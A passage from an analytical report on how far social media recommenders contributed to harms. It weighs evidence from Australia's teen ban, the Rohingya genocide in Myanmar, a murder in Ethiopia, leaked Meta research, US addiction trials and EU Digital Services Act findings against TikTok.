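These results concern access and use. Nowak (2026), in *What can we learn from Australia's social media ban for teens?*, reports that the Stanford Social Media Lab is working with the government to evaluate the ban, but the drop in use may be too small to produce a detectable effect on mental health. Suppose giving up social media improves a child's mental health by 0.1 standard deviations, roughly the college effect divided by the share of students who joined Facebook. If 4.4% of children stop, the average improves by 0.0044 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 810,000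 children in each of two groups, so a finding of no change would be little evidence that the platforms are harmless.

The ban also began across Australia at once, so no under-16s there can serve as an unaffected comparison group. Researchers could compare 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds, but many of them are friends, so the ban affects both. They could also compare children before and after the ban, but other influences, such as the school term or a new app, could explain any difference.

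Partial compliance could even do harm. In the invented example, the student is worst off when she leaves and her classmates stay. A child who obeys the ban while most of the class gets around it is in the same position. If Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues' findings apply to younger teenagers, the first children to lose their accounts could become lonelier, even though a ban that nearly everyone followed would make them better off. Researchers could test this by comparing schools where most pupils have left the platforms with schools where only a few have, if they can also account for why compliance differs.

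## Ethnic violence in Myanmar and Ethiopia

Evidence on the worst violence that people have blamed on a recommender consists of posts, witnesses' accounts, leaked company documents and court records from two countries. It does not include studies of whole populations, which need places that differ in their access to a platform. In Myanmar, the army and its supporters drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh in 2017. In Ethiopia, the son of a man killed during the civil war of 2020 to 2022 accuses Facebook of promoting calls for his father's murder.

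### A country that came online through Facebook

Military governments censored everything published in Myanmar from 1962 to 2011. According to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), only 0.23% of the population used the internet in 2011. A nominally civilian government then opened the telephone market, and internet use had risen to 26% by 2017. Facebook had about 10 million users there in 2016 and 20 million in 2018. Shops sold phones with the app already installed and often set up the customer's profile. From July 2016, people could use basic versions of Facebook without paying for data.

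Many people used Facebook as their main source of news, and also as a search engine and a marketplace. They tended to trust it because their friends posted there and the government used it for official announcements. Someone who saw a false story on Facebook often had nowhere else to check it.

### Warnings before 2017

Hostility to the Rohingya was much older than Facebook. For decades the state had restricted their movement, schooling and health care. In 2012, fighting between Buddhist civilians and Muslims in Rakhine State, where most Rohingya lived, killed many people and destroyed thousands of homes. Radical Buddhist nationalists, the best known of whom belonged to a group called Ma Ba Tha, then campaigned on Facebook against a supposed Muslim takeover. U Wirathu, a monk linked to the group, said in 2016 that he had always written books and given sermons, but that few people would have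 known his opinions without the internet.

In July 2014 a false rumour spread online that two Muslim tea-shop owners in Mandalay had raped a Buddhist employee. Wirathu shared it on his Facebook page and told Burmans to be ready, and four days of rioting killed two people and injured at least 14. The authorities blocked Facebook in the city, reportedly after failing to reach anyone at the company.

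Activists warned Facebook repeatedly between 2012 and 2017. Some travelled to its headquarters in California and told staff that the company risked contributing to a genocide. In 2014 Matt Schissler, an academic working in Myanmar, argued that the spread of social media, with its filtering algorithms, could strengthen the justifications people gave for mass violence.

Facebook had few people who could act on such warnings. In mid-2014 its staff told activists that one Burmese-speaking moderator, based in Dublin, covered Myanmar. In June 2017 Victoire Rio, who worked at a technology centre in the country, told visiting Facebook staff that the tool for reporting posts did not work. They answered that reviews took six hours on average. Rio and colleagues tested this and found that most posts they reported waited more than 48 hours, if anyone reviewed them at all. A Rohingya community educator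 told Amnesty International that he had reported anti-Rohingya material more than 100 times since 2014 and that Facebook had never acted on it.

### Celebrity pages run by the army

The army ran its own campaign, much of it covertly. The UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which collects evidence for prosecutions, analysed part of the campaign in *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024). It examined 43 Facebook pages, most with no visible connection to the military. Some covered celebrity news and popular culture, according to The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024). The pages often shared administrators and editors, and people posted to them from internet addresses that the military also used. Dawn reported that identical material sometimes appeared on several pages within minutes.

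The investigators counted 10,485 items containing hate speech between July and December 2017, or about 57 a day. A New York Times investigation, summarised by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre in *Myanmar military were prime operatives behind systemic, highly secretive Facebook campaign*, traced the military's Facebook campaign back half a decade. The newspaper reported that hundreds of soldiers had created false accounts and pages and timed their posts for when most people were online.

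Other parts of the campaign were open. The commander-in-chief's office had a page with about 2.9 million followers. On 1 September 2017, a week after the main operation began, the commander, Min Aung Hlaing, declared on his own page that the country "has no Rohingya race". Civilian leader Aung San Suu Kyi's page regularly carried photographs of villagers allegedly killed by "extremist Bengali terrorists". "Bengali" is a slur for the Rohingya that presents them as migrants from Bangladesh.

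### The operations and the genocide ruling

Myanmar's army carried out what it called clearance operations in two waves. *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?* (Solomon, 2026) dates the first from October 2016 to February 2017, when about 87,000 Rohingya fled. The second began on 25 August 2017, after a Rohingya armed group attacked police and army posts. Soldiers, sometimes with local civilians, killed and raped villagers and burned their homes. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the evidence supports an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths, and the attackers destroyed all or part of about 392 villages.

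On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. The judges treated the army's hate campaign, including its coordinated use of Facebook, as part of the evidence that the state intended to destroy the group. They found that the campaign and a history of discriminatory laws had "created an atmosphere that was conducive to the violence". But they voted 14 to one to reject the claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited genocide.

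The ruling is weaker evidence about Facebook's effect than it may appear. The court hears disputes between states, so it had no power to judge the company. It also used the posts mainly to establish the army's intentions, and a general's post is evidence of his intentions even if nobody reads it.

### What the UN, BSR and Amnesty had to go on

Three inquiries looked more directly at the company. The first, by the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar, reported in 2018 and identified more than 150 public accounts, pages and groups that regularly spread hate speech against Muslims. In one example, a meteorologist with over 1.5 million followers called on people to unite against a "common enemy". The post had drawn 47,000 reactions and nearly 10,000 shares by August 2018, and several commenters called for the "eradication" of the Rohingya.

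The mission described the role of social media as "significant". *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018), on the international law blog Opinio Juris, examines that passage. The mission also linked particular viral posts to particular acts of violence, and called the connection "more than circumstantial". But it complained that Facebook had not supplied comprehensive data on hate speech in Myanmar, and asked for an independent study of how far posts had led to violence. Chris Sidoti, one of the mission's three members, later told Amnesty International that it had no information on how Facebook's algorithms worked. Its findings therefore cover what people posted and how others responded, but not how much of the posts' audience came from Facebook's ranking.

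Facebook commissioned and paid for the second inquiry, the consultancy BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). BSR worked on it from May to September that year and kept control of the text. The assessment concluded that people had used Facebook to spread hatred and that posts "have been linked to offline violence", but it considered the relationship between posts and violence "not fully understood". In *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), Opinio Juris called the assessment anodyne and disputed press reports that treated it as a confession.

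The closest thing to a confession is Facebook's own statement, *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018). Warofka wrote for the company that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence, and he listed investments in staff, technology and partnerships. The admission concerns moderation and misuse by others, and does not mention ranking.

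Amnesty International makes a much stronger claim, that Facebook's algorithms "proactively amplified" incitement against the Rohingya and that the company "substantially contributed" to the harm. Its researchers interviewed ten Rohingya activists and refugees and twelve other people, including former Facebook staff. They also read internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen had disclosed to the US Congress in 2021. Meta told them that its investments in Myanmar since 2017 had been significant, but that it could not discuss the earlier period because of pending lawsuits. It declined a later invitation to answer the allegations.

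### Four reasons a post could spread

Facebook may have contributed to the violence in Myanmar in four ways: by hosting hateful posts, by moderating too little in Burmese, by failing to stop the army's organised manipulation, and by ranking hateful posts higher than a chronological feed would have. Each calls for a different remedy, so it matters which the evidence supports.

Facebook's role as a host is the easiest to establish. Some of the material never passed through a ranked feed. In 2018 activists wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about chain messages on Messenger, Facebook's private messaging service. The messages warned Buddhists of attacks by Muslims and Muslims of attacks by Buddhists, and violent incidents followed. An aid worker who had given an interview about the violence in 2017 found a picture of his passport circulating on Facebook with calls to kill him. It had about 200 shares when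 he first saw it, and within hours the UN advised him to leave the country. That post could have reached someone willing to act on it however the feed was designed.

Facebook's failure to moderate content in Myanmar is also well documented, though its exact size is not. Cecilia Kang and Sheera Frenkel, in their book on the company, count five Burmese speakers monitoring 18 million users in April 2018. Two months later, Facebook told American legislators that it had added "dozens" over the previous two years. Both figures are very small for so many users. Facebook (2018) reported that, after improving its detection, it acted on about 64,000 pieces of content in Myanmar in a single quarter.

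The evidence of manipulation comes from the administrators and internet addresses behind the army's pages. People who followed one of these pages for celebrity gossip had chosen to see its posts, so a chronological feed would have shown them the hate speech too, along with any that their friends posted. Maung Sawyeddollah, a Rohingya activist, told Amnesty International that he began to see many more attacks on his people after he added friends from other ethnic groups.

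These causes multiply each other's effects. For example, a hypothetical hateful post might reach 1,000 people an hour in a chronological feed and 2,000 an hour in a ranked one. Moderators might remove it after 48 hours, roughly what Rio's test found, or after the six hours that Facebook's staff had mentioned.

| People who see the post | Removed after 48 hours | Removed after 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
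| Ranked feed | 96,000 | 12,000 |
| Chronological feed | 48,000 | 6,000 |

Switching off ranking would halve the original audience of 96,000. Removing the post faster would cut it by 88%, and if the army had not written the post, there would have been no audience. These reductions add up to far more than 100%, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the audience was due to each cause. One can only ask how much smaller the audience would have been without one of them. Moderation looks more important than ranking here because of the numbers invented for the example. If ranking multiplied the audience by ten instead of two, switching it off would cut the audience by 90%, slightly more than faster removal would.

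### Amplification, and whether there was a loop

The internal documents that Amnesty International quotes at greatest length are imperfect evidence of how much ranking added to the violence in Myanmar. They date from 2019 and 2020, so they describe Facebook after its 2018 ranking change, which is not quite the system that people in Myanmar used during the violence.

The most informative of them is a December 2019 post by an employee, who explained that Facebook made separate predictions of what users would engage with and what they would pass on to others, and that a comment expressing hatred of a post could still help it spread. When recent experiments removed some of the predictions about passing posts on, measures of misinformation and hate improved. This is good evidence that Facebook's ranking at the time amplified misinformation and hate across the platform. The employee also asked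 what happens when a company introduces virality to places where people are "pre-disposed to believe the worst about vulnerable ethnic groups", and answered that nobody knew.

In 2016, before the main violence in Myanmar, Facebook's researchers studied political groups in Germany and concluded that the company's own recommendations accounted for 64% of all joins to extremist groups. Joining a group affects what someone sees for as long as they stay in it, much as following new accounts did in the experiment on X. However, some of the people who joined might have found the groups anyway, and the study does not cover Myanmar.

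The best evidence from Myanmar itself concerns a set of stickers that Facebook released after the Mandalay riots to support a local campaign called Panzagar, or "flower speech". People could post these peaceful stickers in reply to hate speech. An activist who helped promote the campaign said that the ranking system counted the stickers as signs that people were enjoying a post, and showed the post to more users.

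If the activist was right, engagement changed what people saw, which is one link in a feedback loop. But the activist was judging from outside the company, and a post can gain reach in the hours after people respond to it without the system learning anything lasting. In a loop involving retraining, responses to anti-Rohingya posts would also lead later versions of the model to rank similar posts higher. None of the documents discussed here shows this happening in Myanmar.

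Other evidence cannot separate the effect of ranking from the effect of how much hate people posted. The aid worker recalled that in 2017 people's feeds showed nothing but hatred of the Rohingya. Strong amplification could produce such feeds, but so could a great many hateful posts that the ranking treated like any others. The researcher Raymond Serrato analysed 15,000 posts in a group of 55,000 Ma Ba Tha supporters and found that interactions jumped by 200% around 24 and 25 August 2017, when the Rohingya armed group attacked. The attacks, rather than ranking, evidently set off this surge, although ranking by engagement would then tend to spread the posts further.

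Ranking probably amplified anti-Rohingya posts, because they drew a great deal of engagement and Facebook used engagement to rank posts. It is unknown whether ranking increased their audience slightly or many times over. A retraining loop is plausible for the same reason, but so far it has only been inferred from how recommenders generally work.

### Would the army have attacked anyway?

Myanmar's army had its own reasons and means for attacking the Rohingya. *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (deHahn, 2026) lists discriminatory laws and earlier military operations among the grounds for the court's finding of intent. The violence of 2012 broke out when hardly anyone in Myanmar was online. Only 0.23% of its roughly 50 million people, or about 115,000, had used the internet in the previous year. In 2017 soldiers took part in an organised operation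 under a chain of command, and Myanmar still maintains that it was fighting terrorists. The court's six dissenting judges thought that the army might have intended to expel or collectively punish the Rohingya rather than destroy them, but on either view the army itself decided to attack.

This supports the position Facebook took for years. According to PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022), Facebook claimed that it was a neutral platform misused by malicious people and that it had moderated too little.

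However, the older conflict explains less about why civilians took part. Refugees described local people attacking them with knives as they fled, and the court found that Myanmar had done nothing to hold back civilians who joined in. Rio argues that the public overwhelmingly supported the army because people had been reading its version of events on Facebook for years. Wide support may have made the operation less risky for the generals. They assigned hundreds of people to the Facebook campaign, so they presumably expected it to help, though they may have been wrong.

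Mohamed Ayas, a Rohingya schoolteacher, told Amnesty International that his people had lived peacefully beside other groups until religious leaders and the government began spreading hate speech on Facebook. Memories like this are important evidence of how relations between neighbours changed. But the refugees also dated the decline to 2012, when sermons, print and the fighting itself must have caused most of it.

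The argument that the violence would have happened anyway is therefore strongest for the army's decision to attack. It is weaker for the number of civilians who joined in, and weakest for riots like the one in Mandalay, where a false rumour drew a crowd without any commander's order.

### A murder in Bahir Dar

In Ethiopia's war, the federal government and its allies fought forces from the northern region of Tigray, and people elsewhere in the country turned on their Tigrayan neighbours. In late 2021 an attacker shot a Tigrayan chemistry professor outside his home in the town of Bahir Dar. *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world* (Karmi, 2026) reports the account of the professor's son, Abrham Meareg, and of Foxglove, a non-profit that supports his lawsuit. They say that Facebook's algorithm had for weeks promoted posts that called for the professor's murder and included his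 photograph and address. Meareg says that he repeatedly asked Facebook to remove the posts and that the company did nothing.

If the account is accurate, moderation clearly failed, because the family reported specific posts that put a specific person in danger. That ranking amplified the posts is a separate allegation. Suppose one in every 100,000 people who see a call to kill someone would act on it. If 10,000 people see it, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 10%. If ranking raises the audience to 50,000, the chance is about 39%. Ranking can therefore greatly increase the danger from a post that was already dangerous to host.

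This allegation should be easier to check than the one about Myanmar. Facebook's records could show how many people near Bahir Dar saw the posts, and whether they saw them through a friend's share or the system's recommendation. If investigators identified the killer, they could check whether and how he saw the posts too. Even then, one murder wouldn't be enough to establish how much of the war's ethnic violence Facebook caused.

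### The lawsuits at the end of 2026

No court has decided whether Facebook's ranking contributed to the killings in Myanmar or Ethiopia. Meareg filed his case in Kenya in 2022, and it had not been heard by late August 2026.

Rohingya plaintiffs began parallel legal actions in the United States and the United Kingdom in December 2021. In the American case, two women allege that algorithms Facebook introduced in 2009 contributed to the destruction of their villages. The dispute has centered on Section 230, which largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reports that the women have asked the full federal appeals court for the western states to rehear the case, and that Meta opposes the request. The petition raises a legal question that a court would have to settle before weighing any evidence about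 ranking.

Rohingya refugees have also sought redress outside the courts. They asked Meta to pay for a $1 million education project in the camps in Bangladesh. The company refused in February 2021, saying it "doesn’t directly engage in philanthropic activities". The refugees then complained under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, and American officials took over that complaint in June 2022.

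### Records that could still settle part of it

To estimate the effect of ranking, researchers would need exposure logs, which record who saw each post, when, and why the system chose it. Facebook said in 2018 that it was preserving data from Myanmar, including the content of accounts and pages it had removed. But it resisted giving deleted posts to the countries pursuing the genocide case, citing American privacy law. Frontier Myanmar's *Facebook ordered to release anti-Rohingya posts for genocide case* reports that a judge in Washington ordered their release. The posts would show what people wrote, but researchers would also need the logs to work out what a chronological feed would have shown the same users on the same days, and so measure how much ranking had added to their exposure to such posts.

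Testing for a feedback loop would also require old versions of the model. Researchers could have the models from August 2016 and August 2017 score the same posts for the same users. If the later model gave anti-Rohingya posts a larger advantage over other posts, retraining probably increased the reach of anti-Rohingya posts. Researchers would still have to find out whether users had become more hostile because of the feed or because of events such as the attacks on police outposts.

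To measure Facebook's effect, researchers would also need a comparison region. Amnesty International cites a study of Rwanda by David Yanagizawa, who found that killings during the 1994 genocide were 65 to 77% higher in villages that could receive a radio station broadcasting propaganda than in villages that could not. Mobile coverage also reached some parts of Myanmar before others, but the army attacked where the Rohingya lived, whether or not the area had a signal, so comparing all attacks would reveal little about Facebook. Like the studies of hate crime in Germany and Russia, such a comparison would also measure the effect of the whole platform rather than its recommender system. The 2014 block of Facebook in Mandalay was a brief natural experiment, but it affected one city during one riot, and the authorities may have taken other measures at the same time.

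A study's outcome measure has to include people who were offline, since well over half of Myanmar's population had no Facebook account in 2018. Refugees often distinguish soldiers from local civilians in their testimony. Researchers could combine this testimony with phone companies' records to test whether civilians joined in the violence more often near villages that got a phone signal earlier.

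## Company documents, trials and regulators' findings

Researchers could settle some of the questions about Myanmar with Facebook's exposure logs and old models, but only the company has access to them. Outsiders know about platforms' own research mostly through leaks and lawsuits. The risk assessments that the European Union requires of large platforms are a newer source.

### Research written for colleagues

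Company researchers can find out what each user saw and which recommendation led them to it, while academics usually have to reconstruct this with bots or browser extensions. But the company's findings often reach the public as a line on a slide, without the sample size, the questions asked or any outside review. The best-known leak, Frances Haugen's, consists of thousands of documents, which Congress received in redacted form, according to NPR's *The Facebook Papers*.

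The documents now public are also a skewed sample. After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence*, which argues that social media directly harms many adolescents, catalogues 31 internal Meta studies that whistleblowers leaked or that emerged through litigation. Whistleblowers and plaintiffs' lawyers have little reason to release a study that found no harm, and companies have the opposite incentive when they choose what to publish. A large platform can run more than 10,000 experiments a year, so 31 studies reveal little about what a typical experiment found.

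Employees often wrote internal documents to persuade their superiors. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) reported in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* that a Facebook team told senior executives on a 2018 slide that "our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness". Employees were seeking approval at the time for changes that might lower engagement, so they had a reason to describe the problem in strong terms. The slide is good evidence of what they believed, but not of how large the effect was.

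Slides also leave out qualifications. A 2019 slide about Instagram had the line "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". According to The Wall Street Journal (2021), the line summarised research on girls who already had such issues. If 40% of girls had them, for example, a third of that group would be about 13% of all girls. The researchers had also asked girls how they thought Instagram affected them, and their answers can differ from its actual effect.

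### Who joined extremist groups, and how

The estimate that Facebook's recommendations accounted for 64% of joins to extremist groups, mentioned in connection with Myanmar, comes from a 2016 presentation credited to Monica Lee, a sociologist at Facebook. Most of the recommended joins came through the "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover" tools. Lee found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups. Most of these groups were private or secret, so outsiders could hardly have done this study.

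The company presumably counted the people who joined by clicking on a recommendation. The effect of the recommendations depends on how many of those people would have joined anyway, as the table shows.

| Recommended joiners who would have joined anyway | Joins without recommendations, for every 100 with them | Increase due to recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 178% |
| A quarter | 52 | 92% |
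| Half | 68 | 47% |
| Three-quarters | 84 | 19% |

Facebook could have measured the increase in joins by hiding these recommendations from a random group of users for a few months. Without such a test, the 64% figure is compatible with anything from a small increase to a near tripling.

It would also help to know the share for ordinary groups, such as gardening clubs. If recommendations accounted for 64% of those joins too, the system was helping all groups to grow rather than favouring extremist ones. Extremist groups would still have gained members, but the remedy would be to exclude them from recommendations rather than to look for a bias in the ranking.

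### Carol Smith's first week

In 2019, Facebook researchers set up a profile for a fictitious conservative woman, Carol Smith, whose only stated interests were politics, parenting and Christianity. According to The Daily Beast's *Facebook Fed Its Own Researchers QAnon Garbage*, within two days Facebook was steering her towards QAnon, the conspiracy theory that Donald Trump was fighting a secret ring of child abusers. Within a week, it had recommended groups devoted to other conspiracy theories.

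*Facebook is radicalizing its users* (2021), a repost of an NBC News report, quotes Facebook's response that this was a study of a single virtual user, though the company also called it an excellent example of its research. The objection is fair, because one account shows that the system could lead a user to QAnon but not how often it did. If the system led only 5% of such accounts to QAnon and 30 employees each tried one account, there would be a 79% chance that at least one of them saw the result and had something striking to write up.

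The system had only two days to learn from Carol's own clicks, so it probably relied on what it had learned from other people with similar interests, some of whom had joined QAnon groups. If so, an earlier feedback loop among those users shaped what it recommended to Carol. Simulations that follow how one user's taste drifts would miss this effect.

The campaign group Media Matters describes another internal test, in which violent images about India and Pakistan filled an account's feed within three weeks. It is unclear from a single account whether the system favoured such images or many people were posting them during a period of tension. Researchers could have separated the two explanations by giving a second account with the same connections a chronological feed.

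The New Republic quotes NBC News' conclusion that Facebook's internal research consistently found the platform pushing some users into "rabbit holes". NBC said these users were a small share of the total but could still number in the millions. That estimate reflects Facebook's size (for example, 0.1% of three billion users is three million), not a count of people found to have been radicalised.

### The same people every day?

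A 2019 internal report, which TIME described from Haugen's disclosures, estimated that each day 11% of Facebook users saw content marked as disturbing, 39% saw content that could be considered hateful, and 32% saw borderline nudity. Facebook's research also indicated that Black, elderly and low-income users were among those most harmed by disturbing content.

Daily percentages do not show how often the same person sees disturbing posts. If the same 11% of users saw them every day, the other 89% would never see any. If a random 11% saw them each day, 97% of users would see at least one within 30 days, but few would see many. A feedback loop would bring exposure closer to the first case, because people who stop to look at disturbing posts would get more of them. The company could check this by counting each person's exposures over a month and comparing the heaviest tenth of viewers with what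 random exposure would produce.

In 2020, Meta researchers and the survey firm Nielsen studied how deactivating Facebook and Instagram affected people, in a project code-named Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to court documents described in Reuters' *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025). This fits the published experiment in which people who left Facebook became less depressed. But participants knew they had left, which may have affected their answers. Like the study of American colleges, Mercury measured the effect of the whole platform rather than of its recommender alone.

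### What Facebook says it changed

Engineers had identified a fault in the engagement measures that Facebook used as a training signal. Someone who engaged with 1,500 posts had a hundred times the influence of someone who engaged with 15. If 1% of users engaged with 1,500 posts each and everyone else with 15, that 1% would supply half of the engagement from which the system learned. Facebook's data scientists found that hyperactive users were far more partisan than others, and some appeared to be bots or people working in shifts.

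A Facebook team led by Carlos Gomez Uribe, formerly of Netflix, proposed limiting the spread of posts that hyperactive users disproportionately favoured. Joel Kaplan, the company's policy chief, worried that this would be unfair to publishers with enthusiastic followers. According to people briefed on a meeting about the proposal, Mark Zuckerberg approved it but cut its weighting by 80%. Horwitz and Seetharaman report that executives blocked or weakened several other proposals, partly because they would have affected conservative publishers more.

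Rosen (2020), in *Investments to Fight Polarization*, responded for Facebook the next day that the story relied on a couple of rejected projects and ignored dozens of changes that the research had informed. He said Facebook had stopped recommending groups and Pages that repeatedly broke its rules or shared stories that fact-checkers rated false, and had reduced clickbait and misleading links. He counted the 2018 ranking change among the improvements, although publishers and political parties had told Facebook that the change rewarded divisive posts.

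Rosen's figures describe Facebook's efforts more than their results. He reported that, of the hate speech Facebook removed, its software had found almost 90% before any user complained. This percentage does not measure how much hate speech stayed online, because a platform that found 900 of the 1,000 hateful posts it removed could have missed another 100 or 100,000. Facebook also declined to tell Horwitz and Seetharaman how it had dealt with the problem described in the 2016 presentation, and Rosen gave no newer figure to compare with the 64%.

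Facebook made its clearest change to group recommendations after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, when it cancelled its plans to resume recommending civic and health groups, according to a Wall Street Journal article in a 2023 House hearing record. This could have been a natural experiment. Comparing joins to these groups with joins to hobby groups, before and after the change, would have given a rough estimate of how many joins the recommendations had caused.

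### American trials over young users

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman who says she became addicted to their platforms as a child. A New Mexico verdict against Meta had come the day before (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). In June, the judge refused to overturn the $6 million Los Angeles verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July, and YouTube followed within days (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

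According to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), a jury found that Meta designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. The finding is about design in general, which can include notifications, autoplay and endless scrolling as well as recommendation. A verdict of this kind does not show how much of the harm each feature caused. The features' effects are also hard to separate, because endless scrolling would hold few people's attention if the recommender filled the feed with dull videos.

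A verdict for one plaintiff does not show how much a platform harms a population, because lawyers choose which cases to bring and the jury decides only whether the companies harmed that person. Suppose that a platform lowers the mental health of one teenager in a thousand by one standard deviation, a serious harm, and has no effect on the rest. Among 20 million teenage users, 20,000 could have strong cases, but average mental health would fall by only 0.001 standard deviations, far too little for an ordinary survey to detect. A platform could also harm everyone slightly without anyone being able to prove it in court.

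A much larger case ended without a verdict. On 18 August 2026, more than two dozen states opened a federal trial in California by telling the jury that Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to young people's mental health. Meta said its safety practices were the best in the industry, according to Law360's *'Profits Won'*. Eight days later, the states announced that Meta had agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms* puts the sum at up to $17.1 billion.

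The size of the payment reflects what both sides expected from the trial and any appeals, so it doesn't measure the effect on teenagers. The central dispute was also about whether Meta had concealed or played down harm, which depends on what its managers knew and told the public. The documents from such cases are more useful to researchers, but a settlement stops evidence from being presented in court, and lawyers can withhold documents covered by attorney-client privilege. Law360 reports that the judge who approved the deal with 29 of the states raised concerns about how Meta was handling that privilege.

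### The Digital Services Act and TikTok's rabbit holes

European regulators can act against a platform that has failed in its duties under the Digital Services Act to assess systemic risks (Article 34) or to reduce them (Article 35), without having to show that it injured a particular person. The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024. In 2026 it published several preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta.

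| Date in 2026 | Platform | What the Commission objected to |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender |
| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | Addictive design, including autoplay and infinite scroll |
| July | TikTok | Settings that let the For You feed recommend older minors' videos to other users |
| 6 November | TikTok | Repeated recommendation of similar videos that may be harmful |

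According to IT-Online, a company can inspect the Commission's files and reply before any final decision, which can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). If TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reached the $186 billion in sales it reportedly hoped for in 2025, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion. *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a maximum of $12 billion for Meta.

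Only the November finding directly concerns a feedback loop. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of a type of video the more a user interacts with it. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, notes that two Amnesty International studies had documented this pattern for children who engaged with videos about mental health.

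The Commission's legal conclusion is that TikTok did not adequately assess or reduce the risk. It does not include an estimate of how many people became depressed. A platform that never assessed the risk could break this rule even if its feed harmed nobody.

#### What TikTok's risk assessment measures

TikTok acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm their well-being even if every video follows the rules. This is an important concession, because TikTok is accepting that harm can build up from videos that are individually harmless. The company's 2025 risk assessment calls the problem "Concentrated Content", and *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok deals with it.

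TikTok does not separately rate the risk it concedes. It gives one rating to all "Online Engagement Risks", a category that also includes dangerous challenges and long hours of use. That rating is medium-high before TikTok's safeguards and medium after them. Isola finds little information on how often similar videos follow a first viewing, whether they become more extreme, or whether such sequences keep people watching longer.

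TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, which avoid recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes. The company does not disclose how much repetition it allows. As evidence for the medium rating, it cites removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that dispersion applies to videos that break no rule. If one teenager gets 40 permitted videos about despair in a day and another gets four, the number of removals is the same for both. TikTok also reports how many people use its tools for controlling the feed, but not whether the tools change what they see.

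TikTok could easily produce better figures by counting how many users receive five videos on the same sensitive theme within an hour, and how many of those users still do a month later. It could test whether dispersion works by comparing these counts with those for a small group without it, though withholding a safeguard from vulnerable teenagers raises the same ethical problem as the holdouts for grave harms.

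### Would these duties have supplied the missing evidence?

Under Article 40 of the Act, researchers approved by a national regulator can request platforms' internal data to study systemic risks in the EU and the measures against them. In principle, the data could include the exposure records that nobody outside Facebook has for Myanmar. None of the studies described in earlier sections used data obtained this way.

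The right also applies only within the EU, so a researcher could use it to ask how ranking affected posts about refugees in Germany, but not posts about Tigrayans in Bahir Dar.

Access to a company's records cannot show the results of experiments it never ran. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* reports that most platforms do not keep holdouts for longer than a business quarter. Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require diligent assessment and effective safeguards, but they do not require a year-long comparison group. A company can therefore submit a long report with no estimate of any long-run effect, and according to Isola, TikTok's report comes close to that. So far the Act has done more to reveal that measurements are missing than to produce them.

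If the Commission's cases lead it to require TikTok to break up sequences of similar videos, it could have the company introduce the change for a random half of adult users first and publish the results after a year. Surveys of both halves would show whether the change made people feel better, and the logs would show whether it kept their feeds broader. Introducing the change country by country could also show what creators post once sad videos stop attracting an audience.
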